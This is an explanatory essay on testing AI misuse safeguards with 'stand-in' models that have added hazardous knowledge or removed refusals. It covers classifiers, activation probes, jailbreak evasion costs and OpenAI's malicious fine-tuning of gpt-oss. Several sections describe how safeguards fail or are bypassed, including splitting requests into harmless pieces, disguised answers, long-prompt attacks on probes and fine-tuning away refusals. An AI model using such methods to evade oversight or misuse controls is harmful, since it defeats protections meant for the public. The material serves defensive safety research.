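# Using models with added hazardous knowledge to test misuse safeguards

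## What is a stand-in model, and what is it meant to show?

AI developers protect their models against misuse, chiefly by people who want help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyber attacks. They can test these protections only on models that exist today, but future models will know more and need the protections most. One proposed workaround is a stand-in model, which is a current model that researchers alter, for instance by training it on hazardous material, so that it can represent a more knowledgeable or less restricted model in a safeguard test. The successor is the future, more capable model that today's safeguards may have to protect.

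Suppose a developer pays skilled testers to get dangerous biological information out of a chatbot, and they get nothing useful. The safeguards may have stopped them, or the chatbot may have known so little that even an unguarded answer would have been vague or wrong. The test result doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the first gives any reassurance about a successor that knows more.

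*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's propensity to answer dangerous questions by a proxy for its dangerous knowledge, which the researchers estimate from benign questions. For example, if a hypothetical model answers 5 percent of harmful requests and refuses the rest, and one in ten of its answers is correct, its users get one usable answer per 200 requests. If a successor refuses at the same rate but gets eight in ten answers right, they get one per 25. The increase would be larger if the compliance rate also rose. In FAR.AI's case study, the gap between safeguarded models and models with their safeguards removed widened with size in both model families studied, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. Two families is a small sample, and the researchers warn that their proxy may overstate the danger if models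 are worse at dangerous questions than at benign ones.

### The layers around a model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from models. Developers use several at once, and the full set is called the safeguard stack.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such a stack at a hypothetical developer. An input classifier, a separate model that reads requests, rejects those it judges harmful and logs the incident. Requests that pass go to the assistant, which has had refusal training to make it decline harmful requests itself. An output classifier then reads the request and the answer together and blocks harmful answers. The developer also uses account controls, which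 include identity checks, suspensions, bans and, in egregious cases, reports to the authorities. It pays people who report vulnerabilities, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on what it has found.

Each layer can fail in a different way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an overview from an industry body, notes that refusal training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so further training can undo the refusals. Filters that judge one request at a time can miss decomposition, in which a person splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Stateful monitoring, which judges a user's requests together and across conversations, is meant to catch this. The taxonomy also lists measures that keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, such as filtering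 its training data, but a developer can't evaluate those measures with a test that deliberately adds such knowledge.

Determined people eventually get past most safeguards, so testers measure how much effort it takes. They look above all for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for most questions in a domain. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives figures from a public challenge against an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, the input and output classifiers that now guard some of the company's Claude models. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions, four did so on all eight, after an average of 50 hours of work. Those hours are an evasion cost, the time a person must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of harmful requests answered. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports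 that testers spent over 1,700 hours on a newer version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, measures the effort in money and finds enormous differences between companies and between domains. Some defences are hardened, while others can be attacked quickly and cheaply.

### Before and after mitigations

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish two versions of a model. The pre-mitigation model refuses nothing and ideally shows everything the model can do. The post-mitigation model has refusal training, filters, or both, and is normally the version the public uses. If a developer trains for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, there is no separate pre-mitigation stage, so the developer has to make a helpful-only model, a variant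 trained to answer all requests and never trained to refuse.

A label such as "without guardrails" or "low-refusal" needs checking in each case, because a capability test on a model that still refuses some questions will understate the model's knowledge. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had described as running "without guardrails" in a cybersecurity study still refused requests, and that Anthropic had not specified how often its "low-refusal" versions refused.

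Testing both versions can give four results, and Bowen and colleagues match each one to a different decision. In the table, "API" means access through the developer's servers, and "open weights" means a copy of the model that anyone may download and change.

| | Safeguarded model refuses reliably | Safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted model shows no dangerous capability** | Minimal risk; API and open-weight release are both likely safe | Release may still be safe, but later models will need stronger safeguards |
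| **Unrestricted model shows dangerous capability** | API release may be safe with restrictions; no access to the weights | No release of any kind before the safeguards are stronger |

The paper recommends that developers measure refusals even on models in the top row. A harmless model cannot do damage by complying, but its refusals help to show whether the same methods could block requests to a dangerous one later. The weak point is the inference from the top left of the table to the bottom left, which assumes that safeguards that work for a model without hazardous knowledge will still work for one that has it. A stand-in lets the experimenter test this assumption by adding knowledge to the present model until it moves to the bottom row, then checking whether it stays in the left-hand column.

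### Three roles that one word can cover

A researcher who says that an altered model "stands in for a dangerous one" may have any of three models in mind.

A stand-in model can represent a future successor that knows more than today's model and sits behind a full set of safeguards. The test is meant to show how hard it would be for a person to get harmful answers out of that successor. The stand-in needs extra hazardous knowledge, but it must keep its refusals and filters because the test evaluates them.

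A stand-in can also represent a model whose safeguards someone has already beaten, whether by a universal jailbreak or by stealing the weights. Testers then use it, usually in the form of a helpful-only variant, to estimate how much the attacker gains. Anthropic used helpful-only answers as a benchmark in its public challenge. On seven of the eight questions, the answers people extracted by jailbreak scored lower on average than the helpful-only ones, with the widest gap at 6.0 points against 9.6. Part of the gap arose because challengers moved on as soon as they had a passing score. The gap is also likely to shrink as models become more capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1 percent for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 percent for the much stronger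 Opus 4.6.

The attacker already has a weak, unrestricted model, typically a free download whose refusals have been trained away. This model sets the baseline for uplift, which is how much a model's help increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Stein-Perlman (2025) points out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that a developer only has to keep its model from adding to the help attackers can get elsewhere, including from open-weight models, stolen models and models with weak safeguards.

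Results from a model in one of these roles don't carry over to the others. A helpful-only model has no refusals to get past, so its score doesn't measure how hard it is to evade the full stack of safeguards. With classifiers placed around it, though, it is a fair test of the classifiers alone. Conversely, if the stack around a knowledgeable model holds for a thousand hours, that doesn't show what a person would gain by getting through later. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat post-mitigation results as a lower bound on the harm an adversary might cause, because nobody can try every exploit. Poor answers from a downloaded model are evidence about what this year's attackers can do alone, but attackers can also send harmless-looking pieces of a task to a strong, well-guarded model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measured this kind of help.

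The method of building a stand-in has to fit its role. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on texts from a hazardous field to try to add parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state from its trained weights without being shown a document. Removing refusals trains the model to answer every request, but does not in itself add knowledge. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and uses a search tool or document store to supply text, called retrieved knowledge, when the model answers. A helpful-only variant, which has had its refusals removed, is therefore a poor stand-in for a successor model, because it lacks one of the safeguard layers under test and may have no more knowledge than the model it came from.

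### Why release decisions came to rest on safeguards

Stein-Perlman describes two ways to argue that a model is safe to release: show that it lacks dangerous capabilities, or show that it is safe even if it has them. Until the spring of 2025, the large developers made the first argument. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguments of this type, recommends demonstrating a margin of safety. Testers give the model easier versions of a dangerous task, and the margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version it can complete and the real task. While that margin is wide, a safeguard failure does little damage.

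Over the following months, four developers stopped claiming such a margin in biology for their most powerful models. Anthropic was the first, in May. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been sufficiently far below the company's threshold, which concerns significant help to people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, so it switched them on as a precaution. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said in June that coming models would reach "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully assist novices with basic relevant training. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI then treated ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August as possibly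 dangerous in this sense. Google DeepMind did the same in August for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as did xAI for Grok 4, which it had already released in July.

Developers' common reason for heightening safeguards in 2025 was that they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on the International AI Safety Report. This did not require proof that a model was dangerous. But once a developer's own tests confirm that the unrestricted model gives such help, the developer can no longer make an inability argument, which claims that the model is incapable of causing the harm, as Clymer and colleagues note. It must instead show that its safeguards reduce the actual risk to that of a less capable system.

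How well companies did this at first is disputed. Stein-Perlman thought their evaluation reports had never supported the earlier claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI gave decent evidence for their new safeguards, Google DeepMind gave almost no information, and xAI made dubious claims.

### What researchers have done, and what remains a proposal

No published test appears to have given a model hazardous knowledge to test a deployed safeguard stack around it, so the experiment is still a proposal. Similar experiments each leave out some part of it.

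Two developers have tested safeguards on weaker models before using them on stronger ones. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its new classifiers in place. It then converted the programme into a bounty on Opus 4. OpenAI applied early versions of its biology safeguards to o3, which was below its High threshold, and reports that the experience improved both its technical systems and its human review. These tests were valuable because they used real safeguards in realistic conditions. But neither company describes adding knowledge to the weaker model, and without that, such a test cannot show how an output classifier would treat an answer the weaker model is unable to write.

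Clymer and colleagues propose almost the reverse arrangement, in which they keep the dangerous model and imitate the safeguards. In their main evaluation, testers who would have been banned receive a time penalty instead. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes adversarially fine-tuned versions that OpenAI made to see how dangerous a model could become, but the concern there was what attackers might do with open weights, outside any safeguard stack.

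The nearest precedent is *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 17 people to play would-be bioterrorists and gave them Meta's standard chat version of Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights, and an "uncensored" variant that the researchers had trained further on virology papers. To imitate a future model with reliable safeguards, they told participants to make their malicious purpose obvious in every request, and the standard version almost always refused such requests. To imitate greater capability, they simply extrapolated from the models' answers. All but one participant found the uncensored version much more helpful, though none obtained everything the task called for in the one to three hours available.

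That design suited Gopal and colleagues' purpose of warning against releasing the weights of capable models, however well guarded. When it is used to test safeguards, the result is fixed in advance, because refusals look near-perfect when attackers may not disguise their requests. The uncensored variant cost about 200 dollars to make and the virology training about 20 more, but Gopal and colleagues found that the extra training did not appreciably increase the model's accuracy or capabilities, so their two models differed in their willingness to answer.

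## Which safeguards depend on how much the model knows?

A model with added hazardous knowledge can test a safeguard only if that knowledge can change what the safeguard reads. Safeguards that decide before the model starts its answer give the same result for this model as for the original. Safeguards that read the answer or operate inside the model can give different results, though the added knowledge isn't always the cause.

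### Input classifiers

An input classifier reads the request, so given a fixed list of single requests, it blocks the same ones whichever model it guards. An experimenter can even measure its block rate with no model attached. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested filters this way in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, using 990 plain prompts and over 5,000 disguised ones. They compared specialised filters with general-purpose language models, which they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. Six general models flagged every undisguised request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while two of the specialised filters flagged none. The models are now old, but the result suggests that an input classifier's performance depends on its own knowledge rather than the guarded model's.

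In a conversation, however, the block rate can depend on how much the model knows. If a knowledgeable model's first answer mentions a technique that the person had never heard of, the next request can ask about that technique. With a less knowledgeable model, the same person would have rephrased the first question or given up. The classifier therefore receives different requests, and the experimenter can't find out how it would treat them by replaying saved ones. The experiment needs people, or software agents simulating them, to talk to the stand-in and respond to its answers. Stateful monitoring also depends on the model's knowledge in this way, but over a longer period.

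If a stand-in model gets its added knowledge from retrieved documents, a classifier that reads the whole input may block a request because of those documents. The block rate stays fixed only if the added knowledge is in the weights or the classifier reads the request without the retrieved text.

### Output classifiers and the system of January 2025

An output classifier reads what the model writes, so adding knowledge to the model can directly change the classifier's input. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an early version of Anthropic's input and output classifiers, both of which are language models fine-tuned to judge text. Anthropic generated their training examples using a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete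 answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user keeps the text that has already appeared.

The output classifier is trained on complete texts, each labelled harmful or harmless. At every token, the classifier estimates whether the whole text is harmful, and the loss function sums the penalties for the gap between each estimate and the label. The classifier therefore learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening. A second term, the usual next-token prediction loss from language-model training, stabilises the fine-tuning.

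There is a complication, because one high estimate ends an answer and a later low one can't bring it back. Training should therefore penalise the highest estimate so far. But then the learning signal passes through a single token, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues start with the current estimate and shift gradually to the highest one:

estimate used in the loss = (1 − *w*) × current estimate + *w* × highest estimate so far

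The weight *w* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

In the main automated test, classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against questions about chemical weapons. The test included 5,681 jailbreak attempts using methods that had not been used to augment the training data. The guarded system refused over 95 percent of these attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model with refusal training alone. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased computation by 23.7 percent. Anthropic has since changed both the models and the classifiers, so these figures do not describe its current systems.

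The test set also depended on what a model knew. Sharma and colleagues dropped every attempt that did not get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. A more knowledgeable helpful-only model would give harmful answers to more of the attempts, so fewer would be dropped, and even the input classifier's score could change while its decisions stayed the same. Anyone comparing a stand-in with its original should use the same list of requests for both.

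### How better answers could change the result

A helpful-only model wrote the harmful answers in the training data, so the output classifier learned from text that model could write. A successor model's answers may contain material that the training data didn't cover. The classifier might still flag these answers based on their subject and style, or it might misclassify unfamiliar technical detail as ordinary science.

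The output classifiers did better on the held-out attempts than on those resembling their training data. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the new methods disguised the requests, so the answers may still have been familiar to a classifier that reads only answers. Second, the held-out set seemed to contain more jailbreaks that damaged the model's ability to answer sensibly, and they suspect that the classifiers flagged poor answers more readily. If the second explanation is right, part of today's detection rate comes from bad answers, and a successor model that answers well under the same attack would be harder to catch. But better answers could also be easier to catch, because a precise and explicit answer contains more of what the classifier is trained to detect. Testing the classifiers on a stand-in that writes better answers to the same requests could help settle this.

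How early the output classifier stops an answer also matters. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and, where the classifier had blocked an answer, cut it off at the point where the system would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17 percent of the attempts, the user would already have received harmful information. A model that knows more might include more substantive information in its first sentences, so stopping it at the same point would more often be too late.

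How much this matters depends on how many requests reach the output classifier. In a separate comparison, on a sample of questions from human testing, attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a helpful-only model and 14 percent against one with refusal training. An input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The 16 percent is low for a model without refusals, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. Still, the input classifier, which is the layer least sensitive to the model's knowledge, did most of the blocking on this sample, so a more knowledgeable model would mainly cast doubt on the final reduction from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

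### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's next version, which no longer reads the request and the answer separately. Attackers had found ways to scatter a harmful request through harmless text, and to make the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. An exchange classifier therefore replaces the input classifier. It checks the request alone before the answer begins, then checks the request and answer together as the model writes. Only the first check is independent of the guarded model.

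In the comparison between the two designs, the older pair of classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* assumes this difference is unimportant, on the ground that earlier work had shown the classifiers to be the main determinant of the system's robustness. But that work varied the classifiers and the refusal training around versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not how much the guarded model knew about weapons. The assumption may well hold for similar models, and a stand-in could test it directly over a larger gap in knowledge.

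An exchange classifier takes about 50 percent more compute to run than the older pair, so the team added a first stage that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal state. It sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which decides by combining the probe's score (weighted 0.55) with a separate classifier's score (weighted 0.45). The system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month without acting on its decisions. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, and it used about one fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute.

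*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the new design's 0.05 percent refusal rate with the previous year's 0.38 percent. That overstates the improvement, because when the team rebuilt the older design to compare the two, it refused only 0.073 percent. The clearer gain is that the new design needs less compute.

### Refusal training

Refusals come from the model itself rather than a separate system, so they depend on the same weights that hold its knowledge, and fine-tuning may change both the refusals and the knowledge. A rise in a fine-tuned stand-in's compliance rate is therefore ambiguous, because the training may have weakened the refusals without adding any knowledge.

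Knowledge could affect refusals in either direction. A model that recognises an obscure substance as dangerous has a reason to refuse that a less knowledgeable model lacks. But recognising harm doesn't guarantee refusal. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify harmful prompts and, separately, to respond to them. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 percent of the prompts it correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered over half. More knowledge may improve a model's classification without stopping it from answering prompts it classifies as harmful.

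Retrieval leaves the model's refusal training unchanged. The retrieved documents can still affect how the model responds, but the experimenter can remove them and check that the compliance rate returns to its original level.

### Activation probes

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the sum is high enough. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. In an example with Google's open Gemma 3 models, *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

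On about 7,000 exchanges from human testing, the best probe was almost as robust as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so together they did better than either alone.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports work that informed the probes Google now uses against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini models. The paper's probes check only the user's input, but they do so using the activations of the model they guard, so changing the model can affect them even though they are input filters.

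Long prompts were the main obstacle. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so one harmful passage has little effect on the score of a long prompt. After training on short prompts, such a probe missed 99 percent of attacks inside very long ones. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected scores short stretches of text and takes the highest score, and it missed 3 percent of those attacks. It did worse on other attacks, missing 26 percent of those spread over several turns and 42 percent of those that an automated attacker had rewritten. In Google's version of the two-stage arrangement, the probe handles the clear cases and passes about 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

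Document length also matters for a stand-in that uses retrieval. If a probe fails after the experimenter adds long documents to the model's context, the cause may be their length rather than their hazardous content. Harmless documents of the same length would provide a control.

### Whether a probe survives a change of weights

Fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe depends on. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes such monitors as tied to the internal geometry of one saved version of a model, and notes that researchers have usually tested them on the version they were built for. A probe might therefore miss harmful requests in a fine-tuned stand-in simply because the activations it reads have slightly different meanings.

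How often this happens is uncertain, but one recent result is encouraging. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four open models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was trained on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger reasoning model. The direction in the activations that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one (0.5 means guessing), changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 across two sets of prompts.

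A probe can still work after such a turn because it measures only one direction and ignores movement at right angles to it. After a 30-degree turn, about 87 percent (the cosine of 30 degrees) of the separation between the two groups remains along the old direction, which may be enough to tell them apart.

This doesn't settle the question for stand-ins. AUC measures only the order of the scores. If fine-tuning lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but a deployed probe with a fixed threshold would block fewer requests. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of one benchmark's harmless but harmful-sounding prompts, so they were partly responding to the appearance of harm. None of the derived models had received training meant to add hazardous knowledge.

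An ordinary probe doesn't transfer between unrelated models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same width, and performance fell to chance. They then described each text by how far its activations lay from those of a shared set of reference texts, which gives different models a common set of coordinates. Probes built on these distances transferred much better. On one set of safety prompts, their average AUC was 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 on a different one. For two newer model families, it was only 0.630 and 0.575, but these estimates are unreliable because few of those models' answers were unsafe.

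If a successor is a newly trained model, its developer would normally fit a new probe to it, so a test on a stand-in should check whether the same training method still produces a good probe once the model knows more. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which fine-tunes models to change their probe scores, distinguishes frozen probes from probes retrained from scratch after each model update. A stand-in test needs both kinds. If the frozen probe fails and the retrained one works, the old probe was out of date. If the retrained one fails too, the training method may not work on the new material. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on an equal amount of harmless text from a neighbouring field, would show how much of the change in probe performance comes from fine-tuning alone.

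### The layers compared

| Layer | What it reads | Can added knowledge change its result? | Which stand-in tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request, with any earlier turns it receives | No for a fixed list of single requests; yes for follow-up questions | None needed for single requests; a fine-tuned stand-in in live conversation for follow-ups |
| Output classifier | The answer, token by token | Yes | Any stand-in that writes the new material into its answers, including a helpful-only one |
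| Exchange classifier | The request, then the answer beside it | Yes, once the answer begins | As for the output classifier, with retrieved documents kept out of its view |
| Refusal training | The whole input, through the model's own weights | Yes, but fine-tuning can also change it without adding knowledge | A retrieval stand-in, or a fine-tuned one whose refusals the experimenter has checked |
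| Activation probe | The guarded model's activations | Yes, and so can any change of weights or of prompt length | A fine-tuned stand-in with frozen and retrained probes, beside a copy fine-tuned on harmless text |
| Stateful monitoring | A user's requests across conversations | Indirectly, through follow-up requests | A stand-in that people or agents use over many conversations |

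## How is a stand-in built by fine-tuning?

The fullest published account of fine-tuning a model to make it more dangerous comes from OpenAI, which did this to decide on a release, not to test safeguards. In August 2025 the company was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which anyone could then download and train further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find out beforehand how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but an attacker can train a model to stop refusing, so that rate reveals little about the risk.

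The results show anyone building a stand-in how far fine-tuning can move a current model towards a more dangerous one.

### Training for compliance, then for skill

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes answers like those more likely.

OpenAI began by making a helpful-only variant of gpt-oss, rewarding the model for answers that complied with unsafe requests. With minor changes to the training settings, the refusal rate fell to nearly zero while the model kept its score on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to OpenAI's model card, the company had made helpful-only versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT Agent, in the same way.

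The team then trained the model to be better at biology. They taught it to alternate between reasoning and web browsing, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown browsing substantially improved scores on tests of biological risk. The training material included public and in-house biology questions and exercises in debugging laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts. They continued the compliance training throughout. They also made a separate version for cyber attack, which improved much less.

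This training differs from that of Gopal and colleagues, who trained Llama-2 on virology papers. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, so it mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows or can look up. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that many harmful capabilities come more from synthesising knowledge of the world than from reasoning, and that further pretraining, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have added more capability than their method did.

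### The assumed attacker

How much effort a developer should put into fine-tuning depends on the attacker they are imitating. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The two assumptions about compute are less consistent than they seem. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI. At a hypothetical price of two dollars an hour, that comes to 4.2 million dollars, so an attacker at the upper end of the assumed seven-figure budget could pay for the final training run. A lack of expertise, data and money for failed attempts is more likely to stop them.

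OpenAI's threat model did not cover some richer actors. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the weights for others to build on. "Worst-case" in the paper's title therefore means the worst that one kind of attacker could do.

### What the biology training achieved

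OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with human experts and with a helpful-only version of o3, an earlier and stronger closed model that the company had judged below its High threshold for biology. The table combines results from the paper and the model card.

| Internal test | What it asks for | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
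| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers on practical knowledge that is seldom written down | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a single strong expert | Between the two | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished protocols that experts have used themselves | 36.4% | Below | Below |

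The one-point lead over o3 means little, since some of these tests have an uncertainty of several points. For the model card, OpenAI tested the release version of gpt-oss instead of a near-final one, and o3 scored higher on that test too.

The model did worst at debugging protocols, even though the team had built training exercises for that task. On ProtocolQA, every model OpenAI tested scored below the median expert's 42 percent. The team also tried using more computation on Tacit Knowledge by having the model answer each question several times and taking the majority answer, but the score did not rise.

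SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, supplied four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well on these as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with browsing. SecureBio also tested the model on design tasks and had people question it by hand. OpenAI reports that the model ranked below o3 in overall reliability and depth in this wider assessment.

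OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in biology. The company also found that on most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and it released the gpt-oss weights. This comparison was biased toward making gpt-oss look more dangerous than the other models, because Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those models, and their worst-case capability may be higher than their scores.

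The first conclusion is harder for outsiders to check. METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests without being classed as High. The classification therefore seemed to depend largely on the fourth test, ProtocolQA, and nobody outside the company knew its passing mark. A developer who builds a stand-in also needs a stated threshold, because without one nobody can tell when the altered model has become dangerous enough to represent a successor that crosses it.

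### Would more biology text have helped?

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and cut several other biology datasets by about half. It did not cut those datasets for o4-mini, which performs similarly on general benchmarks. If the amount of biology text in pretraining matters much, o4-mini should do better on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same compliance training as gpt-oss and found that gpt-oss did about as well on those tests as its general ability would predict.

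They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little, at least quickly, from further pretraining on biology text. This implies that someone building a stand-in may hardly change the model by adding more documents of the same kind. But the evidence is one comparison between two models that differ in other ways, and halving a dataset can leave every important fact in place. The comparison is weaker evidence about knowledge that was entirely absent from a model's training data.

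Research on genome models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, suggests that fine-tuning can restore some abilities that developers try to prevent by leaving viral sequences out of the pretraining data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the genome model Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuned model predicted unseen viral sequences better than the original did. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from the Princeton research centre CITP, describes BioRiskEval, a broader set of tests that also uses fine-tuning to recover filtered abilities.

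These studies come closer than the gpt-oss work to adding hazardous knowledge on purpose. However, predicting a sequence is very different from helping a person with a harmful task, and a genome model doesn't hold conversations that a chatbot's refusals or classifiers could interrupt. The studies support the modest claim that fine-tuning can add something when the original training left a real gap.

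### Fine-tuning against a new generation

Using OpenAI's training methods and assuming a generous budget, Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss roughly to the level of o3, a model OpenAI already offered. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. The fine-tuned model was less capable than the best systems of its own year, so it did not show what a successor could do.

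The final score partly reflects the choice of model, since gpt-oss was never OpenAI's strongest and the same training would have brought a stronger model to a higher score. The size of the gain therefore matters more than the final score. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browsing tool, which leaves a smaller share for new skill or knowledge. They had not expected a little more reinforcement learning to change gpt-oss dramatically, because it had already been through so much before release.

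New generations of models have brought larger gains. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's biology filter switched off. The later version scored 52.0 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, and beat every human expert who had taken it, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. It also beat the experts on SecureBio's other three question-and-answer tests, as its predecessors had.

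The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on 101 virology questions that need no images, while SecureBio's headline figure for GPT-5.5 covers all 322 questions, and GPT-5.5 is not a later version of gpt-oss. Still, the results make it doubtful that fine-tuning alone can make a current model closely resemble the next one. A stand-in made this way may be better at imitating a few specific pieces of a successor's knowledge than its general competence.

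To test the full safeguard stack, the experimenter would also have to train the model only for skill, not for compliance. Even then, the model may lose its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. The experimenter could add refusal examples to repair the damage, but would then be testing the repaired refusals rather than the ones the developer deployed.

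### Practice since gpt-oss

Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, want the OpenAI approach to become routine. Under their framework, developers should always test a frontier model's capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning before making its weights public. A model qualifies for unrestricted release only if the risk is acceptable for both the original and its maliciously fine-tuned variants.

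They divide the people who might modify a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like a model developer's. Only the last two groups could carry out the heavier modifications, but one such team can publish its altered model for everyone else to download. Only one attacker therefore has to bear the cost that Wallace and colleagues assume, and only once.

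Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, as Tse and colleagues describe. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave wider access through its own servers, and released the full weights last, after the safety evaluations were complete.

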